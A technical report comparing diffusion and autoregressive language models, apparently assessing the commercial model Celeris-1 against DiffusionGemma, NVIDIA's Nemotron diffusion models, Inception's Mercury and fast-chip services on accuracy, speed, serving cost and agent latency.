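Outside tests of Celeris-1 measure the whole service, so they can't separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of model size, training data and hardware. Researchers can separate these effects in models whose designs are public, most cleanly by comparing a diffusion model with the autoregressive model it came from. Google and NVIDIA both published such comparisons in 2026.

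### How Google converted Gemma 4

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are the same size and have almost the same architecture, so size and architecture can explain little of the difference between them. The conversion had two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to restore 256-token blocks of text damaged with random tokens. Gemma 4 couldn't do this beforehand, but after a moderate amount of training it gave good answers without reasoning. Its ability to reason took much longer to recover, and at first it often repeated words or steps in its working.

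The second stage combined distillation with reinforcement learning, using answers the model had written slowly, over many passes. The process reinforced itself, because a more confident model met its stopping rule sooner and produced shorter examples to learn from. The DiffusionGemma team reports that this stage raised the average score on two hard tests, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench (a programming test), by 10 points. It also cut the length of answers nearly in half, which saves time but loses some of the accuracy that longer reasoning usually brings.

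### Accuracy kept and lost

Because DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, the accuracy lost through retraining can be measured separately from the accuracy lost through parallel writing. All the scores below are percentages, measured with reasoning switched on.

| Test | Task | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
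| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Harder programs | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert science questions | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Tau2 Retail | Simulated customer service | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| BigBench EH | Mixed hard reasoning | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
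| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |

Converting Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma barely lowered its scores on GSM8K and IFEval, which were already close to 100%, but lowered its score on competition mathematics by 19 points. Across the 18 text tests that the DiffusionGemma team scores out of 100, the average drop is about 8 points. Nearly half of that drop occurs even when DiffusionGemma writes one token at a time, and the rest comes from writing tokens in parallel.

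The split varies a lot between tests. Parallel writing accounts for 15 of the 19 points lost on AIME, where a single wrong digit can ruin a long derivation. On the customer-service test, 10 of the 14 points were lost before the model wrote anything in parallel. A team converting a model for support work therefore can't recover most of the loss just by allowing more passes.

With reasoning switched off, Gemma 4 scored 82.6% on MMLU-Pro and DiffusionGemma scored 77.9%. The gap was 9 points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on AIME. These results are a closer comparison for Celeris-1, which has no reasoning mode.

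The DiffusionGemma team attributes these losses to factors including the short first stage, the emphasis on speed in the second, and settings that suited Gemma 4 better than a diffusion model. Two smaller faults also remain. The model occasionally repeats a common word endlessly, and on image tasks it sometimes fails to close its reasoning. The second fault helps explain why the model scored lower on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, with reasoning (54.3%) than without it (66.0%).

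### Where revision helps

Besides lowering cost and slightly reducing quality, diffusion lets a model revise an early answer as it works out later text. The DiffusionGemma team asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the steps, found −25 and had to correct itself. DiffusionGemma's first draft also had −1, but the model changed it to −15 and then −25 as it developed the working below, finishing in five passes. The developers chose this single example, so it shows that revision can work but not how often it does.

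DiffusionGemma at first solved none of the Sudoku test puzzles and took about 41 passes over each attempt. After the team trained a small set of added weights on Sudoku, it solved 84% and took about 11 passes per attempt. The gains in both accuracy and speed are encouraging for companies with one repetitive job to automate.

### The comparison with speculative decoding

An average DiffusionGemma pass takes 13.56 milliseconds on one H100 and yields 19.74 tokens:

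19.74 ÷ 0.01356 s = 1,456 tokens per second

Gemma 4 generated 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma was therefore 7.1 times as fast as Gemma 4 with plain decoding and 4.8 times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding. The comparison with speculative decoding matters more, because a company that wants a faster autoregressive model would normally try that first.

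That baseline looks weak, though. Gemma 4 produced only 1.40 tokens per forward pass with speculative decoding, while the DiffusionGemma team says the best such methods produce 3 to 6. If Gemma 4 reached that range without slowing each pass, it would generate about 610 to 1,220 tokens per second, and DiffusionGemma's lead would shrink to between 2.4 and 1.2 times. Its real lead over Gemma 4 with a strong drafter should be larger, because checking more tokens slows each pass.

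The two speeds also come from different prompts. The team measured speculative decoding on SPEED-Bench, which includes role play and creative writing, but averaged DiffusionGemma's speed over seven tests, mainly of mathematics, science and code. Diffusion works best on that kind of text. Without reasoning, DiffusionGemma wrote a typical HumanEval answer of 305 tokens in 0.15 seconds, but needed 0.33 seconds for an IFEval answer of 239 tokens. In the team's published examples, extracting data into JSON and repairing a Python program took only two or three passes.

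DiffusionGemma also writes shorter answers than Gemma 4, so users would notice a bigger difference than the token speeds suggest. With reasoning on, its answers averaged about 4,000 tokens and Gemma 4's about 7,200. At their respective speeds, an average answer would take roughly 2.7 seconds from DiffusionGemma and 24 seconds from Gemma 4 with speculative decoding. Nearly half of the time saved comes from the shorter answers rather than from parallel writing, and a developer could get some of that saving by training an autoregressive model to be brief.

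### NVIDIA's models that check their own drafts

*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that can write one token at a time, by diffusion, or by combining the two. The combined mode, which the paper calls self-speculation, needs no separate drafter. One pass drafts a block by diffusion, and a second pass computes what the same network would have written one token at a time. The model keeps the draft up to the first disagreement and adds one token from the second pass. If the draft is "Your refund will come on Friday" and the second pass produces "arrive" instead of "come", the model keeps the first three words, adds "arrive" and drafts again from there.

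Fu and colleagues tested whether learning diffusion harms a model by training pairs of models on the same number of tokens, with and without the diffusion objective, and comparing their scores when both generated one token at a time. Adding the diffusion objective raised the average score by 0.1 points for base models, which have had only general training, and by 0.4 for models trained to follow instructions. Some individual scores changed more. For example, the IFEval score fell by 3 points and the score on a C++ programming test rose by 4. Keeping the ordinary next-token objective during training helped the diffusion mode much more, raising its accuracy from 62.8% to 70.3%.

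The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests. The autoregressive Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 62.8%.

| Mode | Average score | Reported tokens per forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 63.6% | 1.00 |
| Diffusion | 63.2% | 2.57 |
| Self-speculation | 62.8% | 5.99 |

The last figure seems to count a draft and its check as one pass. In a separate analysis on SPEED-Bench, Fu and colleagues count them as two, so the model accepts 6.82 tokens per round but 3.41 per forward pass. The lower number fits the measured speeds better. Self-speculation ran up to 3.3 times as fast as the model's one-token mode on a GB200, a newer NVIDIA chip than the H100, and an optimised version reached 1,015 tokens per second. It was also 2.4 times as fast as Qwen3-8B with Eagle3, a widely used form of speculative decoding. So diffusion can beat a conventional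 drafter even when an autoregressive check decides which tokens to keep.

Fu and colleagues calculated that the pure diffusion mode could safely settle an average of 7.6 tokens per step if the guesses that would survive could be identified in advance, compared with about 3 under the usual confidence rule. The figure ranged from 3.5 for role play to 11.3 for multilingual text. No real system has this information, but using a small network trained to predict which guesses are right gave 1.3 times as many tokens per pass at the same accuracy.

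Google's comparison lists the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model at 49 tokens per second and 1.79 tokens per pass, but the DiffusionGemma team tested only its diffusion mode. Going by these results, self-speculation, the mode NVIDIA recommends for speed, would have done much better.

### Continuous diffusion against matched baselines

NVIDIA also tried adding noise to numbers instead of tokens. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such models, called Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They represent each token as a list of just 16 numbers and remove noise from blocks of 32 tokens at a time. Sigma has the same transformer design and training data as Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, so comparing the two largely isolates the effect of the type of diffusion.

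On six tests of mathematics and programming, the 8-billion-parameter Sigma averaged 71.2%, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 70.2%, and the autoregressive model that Sigma started from 69.8%. To reach its score, Sigma made 256 passes over each 32-token block, or eight per token, which would make it far slower than ordinary autoregressive generation. With 32 passes per block, it averaged 70.2%, the same as Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. The autoregressive model did not receive the 300 billion tokens of extra training that Sigma did, so its slightly lower score is weak evidence about how the two methods compare.

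Distillation made Sigma practical. Yang and colleagues report that the distilled models write 8 tokens per forward pass on mathematics and 4 on code with negligible loss of accuracy. With very few passes, the models began to make syntax errors in complete programs, which would explain the lower figure for code. The distilled 3-billion-parameter model also kept its variety, which matters because a model can become fast by always giving the same answer. Given many attempts at each programming problem, the distilled model solved about as many problems as the slow version did.

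Sigma can check its own drafts too. In this mode, the 8-billion-parameter model ran up to 4.2 times as fast as it did one token at a time. On the project's web page, *Nemotron-Labs-Sigma*, Yang, Guo and colleagues give an average speed-up of 3.46 times and describe it as free, because the checked text is the same as the model would have written anyway. That is true of the finished model, but a buyer would want to compare it with the model NVIDIA started from. Before distillation, Sigma's one-token mode averaged 67.5%, about two points below that original model.

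### Training from scratch

All of these models began as autoregressive models, so their knowledge might come more from autoregressive training than from diffusion. LLaDA had already shown in 2025 that a diffusion model could learn general language skills from scratch, although it performed worse than good autoregressive models. Dream 7B, from the same year, was made by the easier method of converting an autoregressive model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

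iLLaDA, an improved LLaDA with 8 billion parameters, is a stronger test. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and compared it with the others on general knowledge, mathematics and code.

| Model | Training tokens | Average, base model | Average, instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 51.1% | 54.5% |
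| Dream 7B | 18 trillion, then 0.6 trillion by diffusion | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| iLLaDA 8B | 12 trillion | 63.9% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 trillion | 63.3% | 77.1% |

The base models score almost the same, although iLLaDA was trained on a third fewer tokens. More than half of iLLaDA's tiny lead comes from how the researchers scored multiple-choice questions. They ranked the options by a confidence measure that raised its results on two of the eight tests, by 0.6 and 2.3 points. The result is still a good one, since nothing in it suggests that diffusion makes a model learn less.

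After both models are trained to follow instructions, Qwen2.5 leads by 10 points, and by 19 to 21 on the harder mathematics test and the two programming tests. Nie and colleagues think this is largely because Qwen2.5 went through reinforcement learning and iLLaDA did not. Reinforcement learning also helped in DiffusionGemma's second stage, which makes that explanation believable. But they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully matched, and testing the explanation would require giving iLLaDA the same training. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024, so matching it in 2026 suggests that the method works, but not that it has caught up with the best current models.

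### Longer answers and busier servers

Most speed claims for diffusion models come from tests that run one request at a time. Peng and colleagues criticise this and the failure to separate improvements to the model from improvements to the software around it. They add that outsiders can't tell the two apart in fast closed models.

In their own tests, the effect of length on a diffusion model's speed depended on whether the model wrote in blocks. LLaDA reprocesses the prompt and the whole answer on every pass, so its speed fell steeply as answers grew. Lengthening the prompt from about 40 tokens to 920 cut its speed by roughly three quarters on 64-token answers and half on 1,024-token ones. The longer prompt slowed the autoregressive Llama 3.1 and the block diffusion model Fast-dLLM v2 by only about 10%, and both kept a steady speed up to answers of around 2,000 tokens. Settling several tokens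 per pass made Fast-dLLM v2 up to 3.1 times as fast, raising its speed from 46 to 142 tokens per second, with larger gains on longer answers.

Long answers are no obstacle to a diffusion model that writes in blocks. Handling many simultaneous requests is harder, but later models can handle far more than Fast-dLLM v2, which lost its lead beyond two to four. *Efficient-DLM* (2025) reports that its models balanced accuracy and speed better than Qwen3 models at up to 16 requests, but at 32 its 8-billion-parameter model was slower than a Qwen3 model about a fifth of its size. DiffusionGemma lost its lead at a similar number of requests.

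The most favourable result comes from better serving software. Large blocks make good use of a chip handling few requests but waste computation when it is handling many, so the system in *Optimus* (2026) adjusts the number of tokens it works on at once as traffic changes. With one request, it was 5.59 times as fast as autoregressive decoding. With 256 requests, autoregressive decoding was ahead by only 9.3%. The remaining gap is hard to close because the system must process every token at least twice, once to predict it and once to store the result for later blocks.

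The disadvantage therefore remains in the 2026 systems, although its size has changed. Their speed also depends heavily on engineering. In *FlowBlock* (2026), one diffusion system produced 1,471 tokens per second in total from 32 simultaneous programming requests, while another produced 89 and was slower than it had been with a single request. This comparison is between diffusion systems, so it doesn't show whether an autoregressive model would have been faster than both.

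Response times can also become less predictable. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) points out that a half-empty batch still requires a full forward pass, so the compute used for a request depends on which others share the chip. An operator can start a batch at once and waste capacity, or wait briefly for more requests and delay the first one. A bad choice would affect voice agents most, and the median response time wouldn't reveal the problem.

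### Whether safety training carries over

The main results for these four model families don't show whether a converted model still refuses dangerous requests, because the tests don't include any. They cover knowledge, mathematics, code, instruction following and, for DiffusionGemma, customer-service tasks.

Diffusion training may weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. DiffusionGemma started from a version of Gemma 4 that had finished its training as an assistant, but diffusion training then changed the weights, and the customer-service scores show that useful behaviour can weaken in the process. The 3-point fall on IFEval in NVIDIA's matched experiment is consistent with this, although following a word limit is very different from refusing to help with a crime. The order of writing could also matter, because an autoregressive model often refuses in its opening words and the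 rest of the answer follows from them, whereas a diffusion model may settle later words first.

Self-speculation avoids much of this uncertainty. If the check accepts only the tokens the model would have written one at a time, the fast mode should refuse whatever the slow mode refuses, apart from small numerical differences. Developers could then rely largely on safety tests of the slow mode. Pure diffusion lacks this guarantee, so it needs separate safety tests.

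### What these results make plausible for Celeris-1

DiffusionGemma without reasoning is a useful yardstick for Celeris's claims, because its size, hardware and training are known.

| | Celeris-1 | DiffusionGemma, no reasoning | Gemma 4, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 76–78% | 77.9% | 82.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 63% | 64.6% | 73.7% |
| GSM8K | 93.7% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| IFEval | 80.8% | 94.5% | 97.8% |

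The speeds are also close. Celeris reported 0.58 seconds for answers of about 940 tokens. The DiffusionGemma team reports 0.56 seconds for programming answers averaging 859 tokens on a single H100, excluding network and prompt-processing time. Celeris's combination of speed and accuracy is therefore believable and doesn't require a secret breakthrough or unusual hardware.

The resemblance is not evidence that the two models share a design. Many models of moderate size get similar scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and the gap on IFEval is large, even allowing for different scoring. NVIDIA's models approach the same speeds with a different design, which checks every token autoregressively. A smaller model spread over several chips might also approach them.

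Diffusion alone probably doesn't explain why Celeris-1 scored zero on agent tests. DiffusionGemma did worse on simulated customer service, but without reasoning it still completed 57.5% of the retail tasks and 49% of the airline tasks. Those tests are easier than the ones Celeris-1 failed, so the comparison is rough. But they show that a diffusion model can use tools over several turns, so Celeris-1's weakness more likely comes from its size or training.

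A fast reply to a short request is not evidence that a diffusion model produced it. DiffusionGemma needs at least two passes, which take about 27 milliseconds, and plain Gemma 4 would write a five-token routing label in about 25 milliseconds. Both times are well below the 158 milliseconds advertised for Celeris.

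## Other fast models and specialised chips

A language model service can be fast because of how the model generates text, the chip it runs on, or the model's size. Celeris doesn't appear to have disclosed which chips it uses or how large the model is. Rival products help to separate the three factors, because some differ in one while the others stay roughly the same.

### Inception's Mercury models

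Inception has sold diffusion language models since February 2025, well over a year before Celeris-1 came out. Its Mercury was the first one on the market, according to the company's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, in *The Next Step for dLLMs*. Google showed Gemini Diffusion three months later, but as an experimental demonstration, not a product. Inception has since released three more general models:

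| Model | Release | Inception's speed figure, tokens per second | List price per million tokens, input / output | Context window | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | February 2025 | over 1,000 | $0.25 / $1.00 | – | No |
| Mercury 2 | February 2026 | 1,009 | $0.25 / $0.75 | 128,000 | Yes |
| Mercury 2.5 | September 2026 | 1,107 | $0.20 / $0.75 | 260,000 | Yes |
| Mercury 3 | October 2026 | 1,068 | $0.20 / $0.70 | 1 million | Yes |

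Mercury's speed has barely changed, although Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* puts Mercury 3 at more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. Size may still slow a diffusion model, because the speeds weren't all measured on the same chips. Inception measured the first Mercury on H100 chips, whereas the Mercury 2 figure comes from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. If Mercury 3 is a mixture-of-experts model, its total size is also a poor guide to the work in a forward pass. Software improvements helped too. Hiner (2026) reports in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that Inception used groups of Mercury 3 agents to look for improvements, and that they made the model 16% faster on top of what its engineers had achieved.

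The evidence for Mercury 3's accuracy comes from Inception, which says the model beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, noted the day after the launch that no outside group had published a test, and in early December Artificial Analysis' *Inception* still listed only Mercury 2 and 2.5. Inception's claim is also hard to interpret because both rivals have adjustable reasoning, so beating Luna, for example, could be a modest result or a very good one. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Luna scores 9 with reasoning off and 28 at maximum effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5 ranges from 19 to 36.

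Inception's claim to be four to eight times as fast as its rivals is easier to accept. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Luna at 110–127 tokens per second and Haiku at 156–235, so 1,068 tokens per second would be between 4.5 and 10 times as fast.

Outside scores for the two older models suggest some caution about Inception's own figures. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* announced a 40% increase in intelligence over Mercury 2. Artificial Analysis' *Inception* gave Mercury 2.5 a score of 12 and Mercury 2 a score of 11 on version 4.3 of the index. Even allowing for rounding, that is a rise of less than 20%, though Inception may have used other tests.

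Celeris-1 scored 6 on the same version, half Mercury 2.5's score. Reasoning probably explains much of the difference. In Celeris's own MMLU-Pro test, with reasoning off, Celeris-1 scored 12 points higher than Mercury 2. Reasoning also makes Mercury 2.5 slower to start answering. It took about 3.6 seconds in those measurements, compared with just over half a second for Celeris-1.

Mercury 3 has reportedly completed some agent tasks, the kind of work on which Celeris-1 scored zero. TinyFish, an early customer quoted in Inception's announcement, reported that it completed half of 50 live web-navigation tasks. This is a testimonial in an advertisement, and with 50 tasks, chance alone could move the result by more than ten percentage points. Still, like DiffusionGemma's customer-service scores, it makes diffusion a less likely cause of Celeris-1's zeros.

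Inception now competes directly for the short tasks Celeris recommends for Celeris-1. Inception's Mercury Decide classifies text in large volumes, Mercury Router picks a model for each request, and Mercury Voice should deliver its first token in under 170 milliseconds. That is close to the 158 milliseconds Celeris advertises for a whole short response.

The two companies' prices have converged too. Mercury 3's list price is what Celeris has charged since September, and Inception halved it for the launch. Inception also discounts cached input by 90%. Celeris cut its own cached price to about the same level within about a month, apparently in response to Mercury 3, though Celeris hasn't said so. At the launch price, Mercury 3's input costs the same as Luna's and Haiku 5.5's, according to Hiner, so at full price it would cost twice as much.

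### Who else sells diffusion models

Inception alone sells several diffusion language models, so Celeris-1 is not one of only two commercial ones, as it has been described. The description is more accurate as a count of companies that sell such models. Artificial Analysis's early-November leaderboard covers more than 250 models, of which only Celeris-1, Mercury 2.5 and DiffusionGemma are known to use diffusion. Google releases DiffusionGemma's weights, but the leaderboard lists no speed for it on any paid service.

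The leaderboard isn't a complete list. It could miss a service sold only in one country or only to large customers, and a company could use diffusion inside a closed model without disclosing it. Open weights also make the distinction less important, because a hosting company could sell access to an open diffusion model without training one. The evidence supports the longer description "one of two companies known to sell their own diffusion language models through a widely available API".

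### How specialised chips speed up ordinary models

Diffusion gets more tokens out of each reading of the weights, while specialised chips make the reading itself much quicker.

Cerebras makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory on the chip, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Er, of Cerebras, explains that the model's weights stay in this memory. Large models don't fit on one wafer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 23. Cerebras therefore splits a large model's layers among several wafers, and every token passes through the wafers in order. While the second wafer works on one user's token, the first can start on another user's. Each user still gets tokens one at a time, but quickly.

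The most prominent model on these chips is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose "Ultrafast" mode began in August 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes its top speed of 750 tokens per second as up to 14 times that of the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54. Whole tasks speed up less. In Cerebras's own test on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time went on steps that faster writing can't shorten, such as running tools. The same limit would apply to Celeris-1 in any system with other slow steps.

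Taalas, a chip start-up, goes further and builds the weights into the circuit, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. It claims 17,000 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, about 11 times Celeris-1's speed at the start of November. At the claimed rate, a 500-token answer takes 29 milliseconds plus network time. But a chip wired for one model can't switch to a better one. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 that scored 48% on MMLU-Pro, according to Meta, far below Celeris-1's 76–78%.

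### Separating the chip, the size and the method

A tester can isolate the effect of the chip by running one model on two kinds of hardware. In May 2025, Artificial Analysis did this with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Cerebras. The model wrote 2,522 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, 2.4 times as many as the 1,038 it wrote on a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. A year later, MyAINews' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model Nearly 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 wrote 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, 6.7 times as fast as on the best GPU service and 23 times as fast as on the median one. The gap is probably larger for Kimi because it was compared with services that customers could buy, while Nvidia had tuned its Maverick server for a speed record.

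The same two results give a rough idea of how size affects speed. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, two fifths as many as Kimi K2.6, and ran 2.6 times as fast on Cerebras. The difference in speed matches the difference in size this closely partly by luck, since the tests were a year apart and both models use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's models also fit the pattern. The company's smaller coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, exceeds 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.

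DiffusionGemma is still the best comparison for the generation method. It was 4.8 times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding on the same GPU, though its lead would be smaller if Gemma 4 used a better drafter. All three factors can therefore change speed by a factor of two or more, and it is impossible to tell from output speed alone which one is responsible. In May 2025, Cerebras ran an autoregressive model faster than any speed outside testers have recorded for Celeris-1.

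A diffusion model on a Cerebras chip probably wouldn't gain the full benefit of both. Diffusion models are fast because they use the time that arithmetic units would otherwise spend waiting for weights, and Cerebras chips shorten that wait by keeping the weights next to those units.

### What a buyer could compare

The table uses Artificial Analysis's figures, except for Mercury 3's price, which comes from Inception's price list. The speeds date from the start of November and exclude the wait for the first token. The answer times include that wait and any reasoning. Prices are blended. A dash means that no comparable figure was available or that nobody has named the hardware used for the measurement.

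| Model | Hardware | Output speed, tokens per second | Time for a 500-token answer | Index, version 4.3 | Index, version 5 | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | – | 1,581 | 0.90 s | 6 | – | $0.12 |
| Mercury 2.5 | Nvidia GPUs | 1,178 | 4.05 s | 12 | – | $0.13 |
| Mercury 3 | Nvidia GPUs | – | – | – | – | $0.12 |
| GPT OSS 120B on Cerebras | Cerebras | – | – | – | 4 | $0.39 |
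| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 428 | 6.55 s | – | 14 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | – | 402 | 8.29 s | – | 12 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, no reasoning | – | 85 | 6.86 s | – | 31 | – |

No model in the table has a score on both versions of the index, so the table doesn't show how Celeris-1's accuracy compares with that of the autoregressive models. It omits GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast and the Taalas chip because only the companies involved have reported their speeds.

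Celeris-1 generates output 1.3 times as fast as Mercury 2.5, but it completes an answer 4.5 times as fast because Mercury reasons first. These speeds also vary considerably over time. Earlier in the autumn, Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2.5 at only 728–742 tokens per second.

GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, is a difficult comparison for both diffusion companies. It writes at a twentieth of Celeris-1's speed, but it scores 31 and delivers a 500-token answer in under seven seconds. A person reading a long reply may not mind that wait, but a caller on the phone would.

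A fast chip can shorten the wait for a reasoning model's answer. In early November, GPT OSS 120B typically took 10.6 seconds to begin its answer with reasoning set high. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* reported 1.43 seconds for the same model and setting on Cerebras, and 0.62 seconds with reasoning set low. The test prompts changed in between, so the comparison with November is approximate. Celeris-1 also takes about 0.62 seconds to start an answer, but without reasoning.

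### Cheap speed or a stronger model

The argument for diffusion is that it gives high speed at low prices on ordinary GPUs. An autoregressive model can also reach 1,000 tokens per second on GPUs, as the Maverick record showed, but customers rarely get that speed because operators share each GPU among many users. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Maverick at 57 tokens per second. Celeris and Inception sell more than 1,000 tokens per second as their normal service.

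The argument for specialised chips is that customers get a much better model, and that a programmer waiting on a coding agent has no use for a quick answer that fails the task. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast is at most half as fast as Celeris-1, but it was OpenAI's most capable model when the service began.

Strong models may not need unusual chips to run fast. According to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), OpenAI runs Astra Ultrafast on Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the speed of standard Astra. Artificial Analysis measured standard Astra at 50–67 tokens per second, so the fast version should reach roughly 400 to 540. It uses neither diffusion nor a wafer-sized chip, which slightly weakens the argument that either is needed to reach several hundred tokens per second.

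No price has been found for either Ultrafast service, but an older product suggests that fast frontier models are expensive. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, pointed out in May 2026 that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. Even so, 80% of the firm's own AI spending in April went on that mode.

Prices quoted by the software developer Simon Willison imply that Opus 4.6's fast mode cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length. Routing a million support tickets, each with 500 tokens of input and a five-token label, would cost about $104 with Celeris-1 and $15,750 with Opus 4.6 in fast mode. The difference would be worth paying only if misrouted tickets were a serious concern. For a hard programming task that runs once, Opus 4.6 would probably be the better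 choice.

### Celeris-1's position in December 2026

Celeris-1 still has the highest listed output speed. In early December, LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies its data from Artificial Analysis, listed Celeris-1 at 743 tokens per second over the whole request. Beam 1.0, an autoregressive model from Reflection, came second at 347.

That lead is partly due to what the ranking leaves out. No Mercury models appear among its fastest 100, although Mercury 2, at 338 tokens per second, would have placed third. The ranking also gives one speed per model instead of one per service, so it doesn't show the effect of specialised chips. It lists GPT OSS 120B at 196 tokens per second, for example, although Cerebras sells a much faster version. Celeris-1 is therefore the fastest listed model, but it is not the fastest service if Taalas's figure is right.

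In late November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Celeris-1 third for initial wait, the figure that matters most for very short answers. Its wait was 0.69 seconds, compared with 0.19 for Cohere's Tiny Aya Global and 0.44 for Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, both small autoregressive models.

Artificial Analysis now also ranks models by the time they need for an average task in its index, but Celeris-1 isn't included because it has no score on version 5 of the index. High output speed doesn't guarantee a good position in this ranking. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL generates text several times as fast as GPT-6 Luna but took 4.1 minutes per task. Luna on its low reasoning setting took 0.6 minutes, mainly because it generated far less text. That was the shortest time in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

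## Celeris-1 in agents, customer support and voice

Celeris argues that a fast enough model makes new kinds of software practical. The argument is strongest for agents, because they call the model again after every action and the delays add up.

### The ten-step agent

Celeris calculates that a ten-step agent loop takes about 1.5 seconds of generation with Celeris-1 and 20 seconds with GPT-5. That is roughly the advertised 158 milliseconds per step for Celeris-1, against two seconds for GPT-5. The calculation leaves out the tools. If each tool call takes half a second, the totals become

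Celeris-1: 10 × (0.158 s + 0.5 s) = 6.6 s

GPT-5: 10 × (2 s + 0.5 s) = 25 s

The user still saves 18 seconds, but a 13-fold advantage has fallen to about fourfold.

The 158 milliseconds also apply to short prompts, and an agent's prompts grow longer as it works. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that many agents resend the whole history of the task with every call. Artificial Analysis measured an average initial wait of 0.73 seconds in late November. With that wait, ten steps with half-second tools would take more than 12 seconds. The 1.5 seconds is therefore a best case, though GPT-5 would probably slow down on long prompts too, so its disadvantage might not shrink.

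The share of time that agents spend on tools varies widely. Chang and colleagues measured ten agent applications, and in five of them tools and other software took about as long as the language model or longer. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that the model accounted for 40–45% of the time in coding tasks, with the rest going to tools and to starting up the agent and its workspace. But in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71–98% of the time, with the highest share in data analysis. The table shows how much faster a whole task would be if only the model became 13 times as fast.

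| Type of agent | Model's share of the time | Speed-up of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 96–98% | 9–10 times |
| Celeris's loop with half-second tools | 80% | 3.8 times |
| Coding | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 times |
| Operating a desktop computer | Under 30% | Under 1.4 times |
| Automated machine-learning research | At most 10% | At most 1.1 times |

These shares depend on both the task and the model, because a slower model takes up more of the total time. In one workload in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), a faster GPU cut the model's share from 88% to 77%. Each speedup of the model therefore leaves less time for the next one to save. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) adds that a few tool calls take much longer than the rest, so half a second per call is only a simplifying assumption.

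A developer who already has a fast model may gain more by speeding up the tools. In one commercial search application that Chang and colleagues studied, two thirds of search calls were for queries that users had repeated. Storing the results would avoid many of those calls.

Most of the agents in these studies do long, difficult work, and Celeris-1 scored zero on two benchmarks of that kind. A more realistic use of Celeris-1 would be an agent that makes a few quick lookups, which is closer to Celeris's own example.

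### Turning saved time into accuracy

As in the agent benchmarks, errors accumulate if a single failure ruins the task. A model that is 95% reliable at each step would complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time. A slower model that is 98% reliable would complete it about 82% of the time, or over a third more often.

Celeris-1 could use some of the time it saves to retry failed steps. In the 2.5 seconds that GPT-5 needs for one step and its tool call, Celeris-1 could do the same step three times. Whether retrying helps depends on the kind of error and how well the system can detect it. The table assumes ten steps with a 95% success rate each, one retry whenever a check finds an error, and no false alarms.

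| Errors and checks | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 60% |
| The check finds every error, and errors are random | 98% |
| The check finds 80% of errors, and errors are random | 89% |
| The check finds every error, but half of the errors always recur | 77% |

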